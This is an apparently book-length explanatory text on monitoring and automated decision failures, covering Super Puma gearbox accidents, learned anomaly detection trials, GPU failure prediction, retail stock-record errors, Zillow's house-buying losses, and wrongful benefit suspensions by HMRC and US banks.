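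For about 31 flying hours, the operator's engineers inspected the chip detectors and downloaded the data whenever the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. They found no more particles, and no relevant vibration indicator crossed its threshold.

The ring of magnets may have caught some of the debris. The manufacturer had fitted it to keep particles out of the main module, but it also kept them away from that module's chip detector. The epicyclic detector was small, and only part of the oil flowed past it. The crack may also have released little metal, because a crack below the surface sheds no particles until it breaks through.

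The vibration system had little chance of finding the crack. Bearing vibration is weak, fades over a short distance and isn't synchronized with the shaft's rotation, so averaging doesn't help isolate it. Only one accelerometer was meant to cover both stages of the epicyclic module, and some bearing indicators were invalid because the software used the wrong rotation speeds. Jarvis and Sleight also reviewed the known cases of surface damage to planet-gear bearings on this helicopter type between the accident and August 2010, and found that none had produced a visible change in the vibration data.

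The AAIB then asked GE Aviation to run its learned model on G-REDL's data. The model found no anomaly related to the failed gear, and the readings for that part of the gearbox were well within the fleet's normal range. The model used the same indicators, including the faulty ones, so it could not recover information they did not contain.

Laboratory analysis of the oil might have given more information, because it can detect metal particles too small for a chip detector. The manufacturer had stopped supporting this method in 1986. It accepted that oil analysis caught some failures early, but complained that careless use led to unjustified gearbox removals. The investigators recommended adding a method such as oil analysis, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the loss of G-REDL.

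The manufacturer also lacked feedback from repairs. It had assumed that surface damage to planet gears would not endanger the helicopter, so it did not routinely send damaged gears for laboratory examination. A laboratory did examine one gear removed in 2005, but missed cracks that had grown deep into the metal. The investigators wrote that finding them might have led to protective measures before the accident.

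### The loss of LN-OJF

On 29 April 2016, another Super Puma, registered as LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. It was an EC 225 LP, a later model with a similar gearbox, and a planet gear in the same stage had failed. *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that after G-REDL the European regulator had ordered operators to remove the ring of magnets and inspect the chip detectors more often. It adds that the EC 225 LP had a cockpit warning for the epicyclic chip detector, which G-REDL lacked.

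These changes did not prevent the accident. The operator did not know the gearbox was damaged, and the monitoring recorded no abnormal vibration or other warning during the flight before the gearbox failed. Investigators recovered more of the broken gear than they had from G-REDL, and found that tiny pits on the bearing surface had probably started a crack that grew below the surface.

Like G-REDL's, these chip detectors used a fixed physical threshold and did not learn. An assessment after the 2009 accident had found that the epicyclic detectors caught only about 12% of the metal debris, while about 44% got stuck in the oil cooler. Suppose each particle has an independent 12% chance of being caught. The detector would then have an 88% chance of missing a fault that sheds one particle and a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) of missing one that sheds ten.

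Better handling of the particle might have saved G-REDL. There was no warning on LN-OJF's last flight, so preventing that accident would have required a different way of finding the crack or a gear less likely to develop one.

### Testing learned detection on working helicopters

The CAA's trials used an older type of helicopter, the AS332L. Every night, Bristow sent vibration data from Aberdeen to GE Aviation in Southampton, where software compared each component's readings with its learned normal range. The first trial ran for six months in 2006. The second ran for most of 2008 with rebuilt models and a new threshold. Bristow's existing monitoring system ran alongside the software in both trials, so the CAA could compare how many alerts each produced.

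| | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing system | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the learned system | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Existing system, alerts per 100 flying hours | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Learned system, alerts per 100 flying hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Learned system with a stricter threshold, alerts per 100 flying hours | – | 5.3 |

Raising the required "probability of anomaly" from 0.90 to 0.98 would have cut the learned system's alerts in 2008 by 61%. Fourteen of 15 example cases, mostly from that trial, would still have raised an alert. But the developers had chosen these cases to illustrate the system's performance, so the cases can't show how many other faults the stricter threshold would miss. The comparison with the existing system also uses the existing system's unfiltered alerts, although by 2008 its operators could switch on a filter that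 showed them fewer.

The 15 examples from the first trial included six problems that only the learned system had found. Five were faults in the monitoring equipment, and the sixth was a possible gearbox fault. Staff eventually removed that gearbox because of metal in the oil, but nobody told Bristow where the metal had come from. The learned system missed damaged tail-rotor bearings that the existing system had flagged. The developers added a model that used only shaft vibration, and it detected the damage when they ran it on the old data.

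In nine of the later examples, both systems raised alerts, and in most of these the learned system gave the earlier and clearer indication. Four other examples remained unexplained. In one of them, the vibration from a gear's teeth was unusually weak when monitoring began, then returned to normal over about a month.

The CAA concluded that the learned system reduced false alerts, but the trials counted all alerts together, and without strip reports nobody could say how many were false. The developers counted a warning as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary or if the readings returned to normal after the work. A return to normal shows that the work removed the source of the unusual vibration, but not that the part was about to fail.

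Research on filtering these alarms has a similar weakness. *A Time-Frequency Analysis based Filtering Policy for False Alarm Removal* describes a learned filter that removed every false alarm from more than three years of data on two helicopters. Removing every alarm would achieve the same result, so the filter's value depends on how many true warnings it keeps, and two helicopters are unlikely to provide many.

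### Predicting failures in graphics processors

Data centres have far more identical machines, and staff can test a suspect one without waiting for it to break. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that predicts failures in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The version in use predicts remapping failures, in which a processor cannot replace a faulty part of its memory with a spare.

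A processor's temperature and power use depend heavily on its workload, so a high reading may only mean it is busy. In their research version, the team therefore compared each processor with others in the same computer, up to eight in all, that were running the same task. If they all heat up together, the cause is probably the task, but if only one does, it may be faulty.

Each time ByteDance retrains the model, it uses the latest 100 days of data, 80 for training and 20 for validation. The software chooses the threshold that gives the highest precision while meeting a minimum recall. A new model goes into service only if its precision on the validation data is high enough. ByteDance seems to use the same 20 days to choose the threshold and to run this final check, which would make the precision look somewhat better than it will be in service.

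The system checks the processors every 20 minutes and sends at most one alert per computer in 48 hours. After an alert, staff move the computer's work to another machine, then run diagnostics and stress tests. Machines with confirmed faults go for repair, while the others return to service or stay under observation. These tests supply a label soon after the alert, which the helicopter trials could not do.

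In one month on more than 10,000 processors, the system raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them, a precision of 80% (95% confidence interval roughly 69% to 91%). ByteDance keeps the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate recall, the share of failures the system caught. If there were 100 failures that month, it caught 40%, and if there were 400, it caught 10%.

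A separate test on older data shows that higher precision can mean missing more failures. The research version predicted remapping failures with 61% precision and 42% recall, so it missed more than half of them. It gave a median warning of 22 hours for the failures it caught. It waited for several high scores before raising an alert. Without that rule, recall rose to 69%, but precision fell to 29%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 26 failures, which would make them imprecise. The version in service was tuned even more towards precision, because every false alarm means moving work and testing a healthy machine.

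### When is a warning worth acting on?

Suppose an inspection costs 1,000 and prevents a breakdown that would cost 20,000. If the chance of a breakdown is p, inspecting saves an average of p × 20,000. It is worth the money when

p × 20,000 > 1,000, or p > 1,000 / 20,000 = 5%

When the chance of a breakdown is exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 inspections find nothing, but the inspections as a whole still pay for themselves. A manager who judges the system only by its false alarms might switch it off, and engineers may stop taking its warnings seriously, as hospital staff did with alarms from their monitors.

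The rule assumes that an inspection always finds the fault and never does any harm. Let C be the cost of the inspection, L the cost of a breakdown, d the chance that the inspection finds a fault that is there, and h the chance that it causes a breakdown itself, for example because someone refits a part badly. Inspecting is then worthwhile when

p × d × L > C + h × L, or p > (C/L + h) / d

| Inspection | Finds the fault (d) | Causes a breakdown (h) | Inspect when p exceeds |
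|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Misses half of all faults | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Sometimes damages the machine | 100% | 1% | 6% |
| Both problems | 50% | 1% | 12% |

A clean result is also less reassuring when the inspection can miss faults. If the chance of a fault is 10% and the inspection finds half of faults, a clean result lowers the chance to 5.3% (0.05 / 0.95). That is still high enough to justify a perfect inspection at the same price. The first check of G-REDL's chip detectors on 25 March found nothing, and a second check later that day found the particle.

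To use the rule, an operator needs to know the chance of a breakdown, which most anomaly detectors do not provide. GE Aviation's "probability of anomaly" measures only how unusual the readings are, so a value of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance of failure. To convert that value into a chance of failure, engineers would again need strip reports, to learn how often machines with such readings turned out to be faulty.

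ByteDance's 80% precision may be sensible if moving work and testing a machine cost almost as much as a failure, or if staff can handle only a few alerts a day, although it looks far too cautious by the simple 5% rule. Sun and colleagues do not publish the costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether having fewer false alarms was worth the missed failures.

For a helicopter gearbox, the loss from a breakdown is so large that the cost of an inspection hardly matters. As L grows, C/L approaches zero and the limit approaches h/d, so the decision depends mainly on how often opening the gearbox does harm and how often it reveals a fault. The risk of harm is hard to rule out. G-REDL's rotor head had been replaced 150 flying hours before the accident. The investigators found that the staff had taken all reasonable precautions, but they could not exclude the possibility that debris from that work had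 started the crack.

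## Why do automated stock orders go wrong?

A supermarket's ordering program can go badly wrong even though the checkout records thousands of sales a day. Those records leave out goods that were stolen and items that customers wanted but couldn't find.

### How an order can fail to happen

Most stores have no direct measurement of the stock on their shelves. As Kang and Gershwin (2004) explain in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, the program keeps a running record instead:

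new stock record = old stock record + deliveries − checkout sales

The ordering system places or suggests an order when the recorded stock, plus anything already on its way, falls to a limit called the reorder point. As in the earlier milk example, the reorder point is the expected demand during the delivery time plus a reserve called safety stock. The formula is fixed, but the demand forecast in it may come from a learned model.

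Suppose a shop sells one jar of a sauce a day. The program forecasts demand by averaging the last ten days' sales. A delivery takes two days and the safety stock is one jar, so the reorder point is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 jars. The stock record shows five jars, but a thief has taken all five. Because five is above the reorder point, the program doesn't order more, and each day one customer looks for the sauce and leaves without it.

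| Days since the theft | Jars on record | Jars on the shelf | Sales missed so far | Forecast per day | Reorder point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

An automated system can stop ordering a product that has run out if the inventory record still shows enough stock. The record can't fall because there is nothing left to sell, and each day without a sale lowers the reorder point further. Kang and Gershwin call this a freeze in replenishment.

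The wrong stock record stops the orders, and the forecast falls because nobody recorded the missed sales as demand. These two errors have to be fixed separately. If an employee counts the shelf on day 10 and corrects the record to zero, the program orders again, but its forecast is still zero. After the delivery, it will not reorder until one jar is left, although two customers will come before the next delivery arrives.

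### How often are stock records wrong?

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one large American retailer and found that 65% were wrong. The average error was five units, or about 35% of the average stock of a product. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the errors, so a few badly run shops could not explain the problem. Errors were larger for cheap products, products that sold in large quantities and products that staff counted less often. They were also larger in crowded stores and in stores with a wide range of products. These correlations don't show how each error arose.

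Kang and Gershwin describe some of the ways stock records become inaccurate. Goods are stolen, or they spoil and nobody writes them off. A cashier in a hurry scans one of two similar products twice instead of scanning each, which makes one record too low and the other too high. Staff misplace boxes in the back room, or a supplier puts on the wrong label. In one test, a retailer corrected the record for a best-selling product in dozens of stores. Eight weeks later, the shelves held less than the record showed, by an average of 5% of the quantity sold.

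If the record shows less stock than the store has, the program orders early, which ties up money and may leave food to spoil. If it shows more, the program can stop ordering altogether. Kang and Gershwin simulated a year of sales of a single product with average demand of ten units a day. Deliveries took three days, each order brought 50 units, and the reorder point was 41 units, which covered 30 units of expected demand during delivery and 11 of safety stock. With a perfect record, 0.5% of demand went unmet. They then removed stock without recording it and averaged 500 runs for each rate of loss. When losses equalled 1% of demand, or one unit every ten days, 17% of demand went unmet, and when they equalled 2.4%, more than half did.

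Such small losses do so much damage because the errors add up. Losing 0.1 units a day uses up the 11 units of safety stock in about 110 days, and after that the shelf starts to empty before deliveries arrive. Once the record is more than 41 units too high, it stays above the reorder point even when the shelf is empty, so orders stop. That takes about 410 trading days at a loss of 0.1 units a day and about 170 at 0.24.

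Faster deliveries made the simulated store more vulnerable to losses. With instant delivery, a 1% loss left three quarters of demand unmet, because the store no longer held the larger reserve that had hidden its errors.

In the simulation, nobody corrects the record for a whole year, which makes the result worse than in most real shops. But the simulation also keeps the reorder point fixed, so it leaves out the falling forecast. DeHoratius and Raman estimated from their own data that frozen products cost about 1% of sales, and they thought the true loss was higher.

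As an inexpensive remedy, Kang and Gershwin suggest resetting the stock record to zero after any day without a sale. This works for a product that sells ten units a day, because a day without sales almost certainly means an empty shelf. It would be useless for a car part that sells once a month.

The other remedy is to count the stock. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, compared records with counts for about 24,000 products in 11 stores of an upmarket British grocer. They found 64.7% of records wrong, almost the same share as in the American study, with 39.4% too high and 25.3% too low. They then had the stock counted in one small city-centre store but not in a similar one. Sales fell in both stores over the next two months, but they fell less in the store with the count, a difference of about 11% of sales.

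According to Rekik and colleagues, the whole gain came from products whose records had been too high, as one would expect if the count had restarted their orders. But across the 11 stores, such products tended to sell better than others even before the count, and the model does not adjust for this. With only one pair of stores, a local event such as roadworks near one of them could also explain part of the 11%. The result is a good reason for a retailer to repeat the test in more stores, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of the gain from a count.

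### When sales are not demand

Demand can also go unrecorded even when the stock record is perfect. Suppose a shop sells fresh sandwiches and throws away the leftovers each evening. Customers want 10 sandwiches on half of all days and 30 on the rest, so average demand is 20. The program orders the average of past sales. With 20 in stock, the shop sells 10 on quiet days and 20 on busy ones, an average of 15. The program then orders 15, average sales fall to 12.5, and the order keeps shrinking towards 10.

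This is a feedback loop, because each order limits the sales that the program uses to make its next forecast. Similarly, a bank that blocks a payment never learns whether it was legitimate. A safety stock of 10 sandwiches would prevent the decline, but it would mean throwing away 20 on every quiet day.

Better programs use the rate of sales before the stock ran out to estimate how much more would have sold. If a shop is open for 12 hours and sells its 20 sandwiches in the first eight, the program estimates demand at 20 ÷ 8 × 12 = 30. But this works only if the program can detect that the shelf is empty. If the stock record wrongly shows five sandwiches left, the program counts the last four hours as having no demand.

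Lost sales also make new ordering systems hard to judge. In September 2025 the Chinese retailer JD.com let a learned model place some of its orders for 30 days. *ORPR* (2025), which describes the trial, compares storage costs and stock turnover with those under the old algorithm. It leaves out losses from stockouts because sales figures don't record what customers would have bought if more had been in stock. A program that ordered too little would also reduce storage costs. The researchers tracked how often products were in stock, which helps detect severe under-ordering, but not how many customers couldn't buy what they wanted.

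### Do people improve the orders?

Retailers usually let staff change the program's proposals, reasoning that staff have information it lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested this practice in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. An American car-parts retailer had a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

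Following the buyers reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. The overall result was negative because most car parts are old. A new part has no sales history to forecast from, and while cars are under warranty, their owners get parts from dealers instead of this retailer. The dealers buy from the same manufacturers, so the buyers could ask those manufacturers which parts were selling.

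A later experiment at a car-parts chain had a different result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast, and an algorithm then made the stocking decision. Profit was 4.92% higher than with no human involvement. One possible reason is that merchants could contribute what they knew about demand without having to weigh costs and shelf space. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the decision at stake.

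Their web appendix shows when a change to a forecast helps. Let e be the algorithm's error and a the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

Var(e + a) = Var(e) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(e, a)

Merchants' adjustments (a) add variance, Var(a), to the forecast error. They reduce the total error variance only if they offset the algorithm's errors (e) enough that Cov(e, a) is below −½ Var(a). In the experiment, Var(a) was 2,361 and Cov(e, a) was −2,065, so the total variance fell by 1,768. A merchant with no information beyond what the algorithm uses would have a covariance near zero and would make the forecast worse.

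Merchants' changes to the forecasts helped some products much more than others. The changes cut the average squared error by about 60% for new products but left it almost unchanged for established ones, even though merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products. Across the whole range, the fifth of products that had earned the most gross profit the year before accounted for 97% of the net gain, and the changes lost a little money in some of the less profitable groups.

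Supermarket managers may change an order for a different reason, to account for work that the program ignores. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders from the busiest days to quieter ones. The program minimised the cost of holding and ordering stock but ignored the work of unpacking it. The researchers concluded that the managers were improving on the program by considering both that work and the extra sales from fuller shelves. The researchers then wrote a rule that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. So once the company understood why its managers were overriding the program, it could have put most of their knowledge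 into the program.

Staff, like a naive forecast, can also mistake low sales before and after a stockout for low demand. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three stores of an upmarket European chain. When a product had not run out in the past week, staff cut 15% of the program's proposed orders. When it had run out, they cut 21%, although a recent stockout would seem a reason to order more. The researchers attribute the difference to this mistake. The program may instead estimate the lost sales and propose a larger order than usual, and staff were especially likely to cut orders that looked large compared with recent ones.

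When an order was cut for a product that had recently run out, the predicted chance of another stockout was 37%, compared with 15% when the product had not recently run out. Judging by the model's coefficients, most of this gap would exist even without the cuts, because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again, but the cuts widened it somewhat.

The same researchers used 842 later cuts at two other stores to estimate what would happen if the software refused any cut within a week of a stockout. It would have refused 128 cuts, 51 of which came before a stockout. The estimated extra profit was about four times the extra cost of stock and waste. Refusing all small cuts would have affected more than twice as many stockouts, but the stores would have lost more on unsold food than they gained. These estimates are calculated from past orders, and some shelves would have emptied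 even with the larger delivery.

The results differ largely because some staff had information or goals that the program lacked, such as buyers who had talked to manufacturers and managers who knew how many people were on shift. Staff looking at the same sales figures as the program had little to add and could misread them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a change that reduces the work on a Saturday does not necessarily raise profit.

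In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) found that managers and ordering software can work well together even when the software is crude. A convenience-store chain gave some of its shops order suggestions based on a simple moving average of sales. Service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering. For popular products, managers often ordered earlier or more than the program suggested, because they expected a rise in demand that the average did not yet reflect.

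Whether staff order too much or too little seems to vary between shops. *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, The Packer's coverage of a May 2026 report on food waste, blames managers who override AI-based orders because they fear empty shelves. At the European chain, however, staff reduced orders almost three times as often as they increased them. A retailer therefore has to measure its own overrides, by product and direction, before deciding which to block.

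### Zillow's houses

Price forecasts can go wrong in a similar way when a company uses them to buy stock. The American property website Zillow bought and resold houses through a programme called Zillow Offers, which it said in November 2021 it would close. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The whole home-buying business lost $422 million that quarter, as Inman (2021) reported, and profits elsewhere reduced the company's total loss to $328 million.

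Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts, saying in a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2021) that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the quarter, so the write-down averaged about $31,000 each. It was trying to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Together, these figures suggest an error of roughly 8%, which would hardly matter in an estimate on a website but is very expensive for a company that buys thousands of houses.

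A company that buys houses can lose money even if its price forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the company offers $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other. The first owner is likely to refuse and the second to accept, so the company mostly buys houses it has overvalued.

But management used these forecasts to decide how many houses to buy. Zillow sold only 3,032 houses in the quarter, fewer than a third of the number it bought. If it had bought no more than it sold, the same average error would have led to a write-down of about $95 million instead of $304 million, so more than two thirds of the write-down came from buying faster than the company could sell. Zillow also admitted that it lacked the capacity to resell houses as fast as it had planned, which meant that the original price forecasts had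 to stay accurate for longer.

Zillow also could not stop the losses immediately. When it announced the closure, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought.

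## What happens when a system acts before anyone checks?

Zillow lost its own money when it acted on bad forecasts. When a tax authority or a bank stops a payment because of a weak signal, the person expecting the money suffers first and then has to get the decision reversed. The best-documented recent cases concern benefit payments and, as far as the official records show, all of them used data matching or fixed rules rather than a learned model.

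### Child Benefit and the missing flights home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16. Payments can therefore continue for years after a family emigrates. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to use airline passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find these families.

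HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which returned the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The records had known gaps. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the lists include people who cancelled their trip. The records also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

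HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, which produced 4,262 matches. Experienced staff looked each person up in the payroll tax system (PAYE) and dropped 527 matches (12%) because the claimant evidently still had a job in the UK. They dropped another 79 for other reasons, such as the claimant's death. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It concluded that 61% were ineligible and took this high rate as support for suspending payments at once. But the other 39%, or 1,411 families, were eligible and lost their payments while they proved it.

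HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit for the full rollout in August 2025, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided that the payroll check was too complicated for these workers and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

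The matching also changed, because the Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. A family that had spent four months abroad in 2021 and lived in the UK ever since could now be matched. Some of the matched claims were for children born after the absence.

HMRC also wrote a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which it believes was most of them. The letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot, and HMRC had not tested it. Claimants had a month to supply return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records.

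| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel period searched | 12 months | 5 years |
| Payroll check | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
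| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The percentages here are shares of the matches investigated, so the pilot's 61% becomes 54%. In the rollout, HMRC suspended and later cleared 8,829 + 5,327 = 14,156 claimants. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, puts the number of eligible claimants affected at "over 8000", which seems to leave out those cleared by the payroll check.

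The missing check explains only part of the difference from the pilot. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 people first, it would have suspended 18,467 payments, and 49% of those claimants would have been ineligible, still well below 61%. The wider travel period probably accounts for some of the rest. HMRC's explanation is that, from the autumn, it let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence.

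If so, some ineligible claimants may have persuaded HMRC during the rollout that they were eligible, and some eligible families in the pilot may have failed because they could not produce the documents. HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply, so a family that never opened the letter presumably counts as ineligible. Both the 54% and the 38% therefore depend partly on how hard it was to answer HMRC's questions, not only on how well the travel data worked.

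### Why HMRC did not stop sooner

At first HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries in most weeks, then it sped up in mid-September. By then it had opened about 2,000, but the one-month reply period had ended for only about half of them. This was another case of label delay, because HMRC expanded the exercise before it knew how the first cases would turn out.

The number of telephone calls was an earlier hint. It equalled 8% of open enquiries in the week starting 22 September and 13% a week later. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week starting 20 October, more than in any other week. Its count of complaints had not risen, but that count covered all of Child Benefit, so a problem affecting a few thousand families could easily go unnoticed.

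About 800 of the people affected lived in Northern Ireland. Residents there often fly out of the UK and come home through Ireland, crossing a land border where nobody records them, so many of those affected had no return ticket to a UK airport to show.

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It then taught the temporary staff a simplified payroll check and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. This check was less thorough than the pilot's, but running it in August would have spared most of these families a suspension. HMRC had resolved 93% of the eligible claims by the end of December, which left about 1,000 families waiting. It could not tell the auditors how long a typical family had gone without money. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

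HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments by hand. The suspension was therefore not strictly automated, but it took effect before anyone had checked the payroll records or heard from the claimant, and the result was the same for the family.

The exercise restarted in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week. At that rate, the 23,794 enquiries of the first rollout would have taken about nine years. HMRC raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. Staff check payroll records first, and the travel data now include ferries and trains through the Channel Tunnel. Claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and a further month before it makes a final decision.

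### Bank of America's Fraud Filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states on prepaid debit cards. If a cardholder reported a withdrawal they had not made, the bank would investigate. It could compare the location of the withdrawal with the customer's home, look at footage from the cash machine's camera or contact the customer. These reports surged in the summer of 2020.

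On 28 September 2020 the bank replaced these investigations with an automated "Fraud Filter" for any report that met at least one of three indicators. The bank automatically rejected these reports, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The bank also meant to freeze the customer's account, so that the customer could not reach the benefits already in it or receive new ones.

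The order does not name the indicators, but the US District Court for the Southern District of California later described one in its *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025). Indicator 1 covered disputed transactions made with a PIN, so any report of a stolen cash-machine withdrawal triggered it. A customer who had been robbed and a criminal who was lying would submit the same report, and the bank would reject both.

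The indicator flagged every cash-machine report, so its recall and false positive rate among those reports were both 100%. Its precision was the share of those reports that were false, so the flag did not help the bank tell which customers were lying. A withdrawal made with the correct PIN was not necessarily made by the cardholder, because the cards initially had a magnetic strip and no chip, and thieves can copy a strip and record the PIN. Cardholders suing the bank argue that the lack of a chip exposed them to the kind of theft they reported.

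The bank also ran this crude filter on old cases and reversed more than 11,000 refunds to Californians whose reports its investigators had already accepted after reviewing the evidence.

An error in the bank's own process left flagged accounts open from early October to early December 2020. When the bank discovered this, it froze most of them on about 17 December. In California, the rejection letters did not mention the freeze. The bank started sending a separate letter that December, but it arrived several days after customers had lost access to the money, and some never received one.

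To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency rather than to the bank. The main exception was for customers whose hardship complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week. If each had spent 40 hours a week on calls alone, they would have had 30 seconds per call. In August the agency was resolving only 1% of calls. The bank met with the agency often that summer but did not tell it about the filter.

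Customers went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. By the CFPB's count, the bank relied on the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports, or about 740 a day, from customers classed in the order as wrongly refused. The order does not include the number of reports the filter rejected correctly, so its overall precision is unknown.

The filter remained in use until 8 June 2021. An injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred the bank from considering the filter's results when deciding Californian cardholders' claims.

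In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). The CFPB expected customers to receive hundreds of millions of dollars more in redress (*Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*). The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

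The dispute continues. The comptroller ended its order in June 2026, according to Hill (2026) in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*. Perera (2026) reported in *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* that the bank asked the court that same month to break up the cardholders' class action, citing new evidence of benefit fraud. In August a judge largely refused the bank's request for an early win, according to Berg (2026) in *BofA Loses Bid To Exit COVID-Era Calif. Benefits Card MDL*.

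### U.S. Bank and the way back in

U.S. Bank of Minneapolis ran a similar card programme for at least 19 states. In the summer of 2020 it adopted new criteria for freezing accounts and froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people entitled to their benefits. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) faults the bank for giving customers no adequate way to prove their identity and recover their money. It does not find that the criteria broke the law.

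At first the bank told customers to submit documents by fax or through its website. Those who faxed had to send an identity document, a Social Security card and a tax document. Staff rejected some faxes as illegible, so people had to resend them. In late September 2020 the bank introduced a phone app that compared an identity document with a photo of the customer, but its call centre kept telling many people to fax their documents. Data from December showed that half of the app submissions failed. The bank froze some customers' accounts again after they had proved who they were.

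Customers whose accounts U.S. Bank froze between August and November 2020 waited a month or longer, on average, to regain access. According to the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association*, the order required the bank to pay $5.7 million in redress and a $15 million penalty, and the comptroller imposed a further $15 million penalty. U.S. Bank, too, neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended the consent order early, after the bank had paid the penalty and the redress, and did not revisit the findings.

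### Fraud findings without a person in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency let its software declare people guilty of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It used fixed rules to compare claims with other records, such as employers' wage reports, and sent a questionnaire to people whose records disagreed. A claimant who did not answer in time could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount.

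Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Its wider review, completed in 2017, reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped, but their involvement did not prevent frequent errors.

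### How a weak signal becomes a penalty

All these organisations started with a real reason for suspicion, such as a missing return flight or a mismatch in wages. Their mistake was to treat it as proof when they could have tested it with information they already held or could easily obtain, such as payroll records or footage from a cash machine.

Checks of this kind take staff time for every case, so organizations drop them first when volumes rise or staff are short. HMRC dropped its payroll check because it lacked experienced people, but the forecasts for its rollout still came from the pilot, which had included the check. Bank of America stopped its investigations after reports surged and it noted in an internal presentation that it could not manage detailed reviews at that volume. U.S. Bank fits this pattern less well because its main failure came after the freeze.

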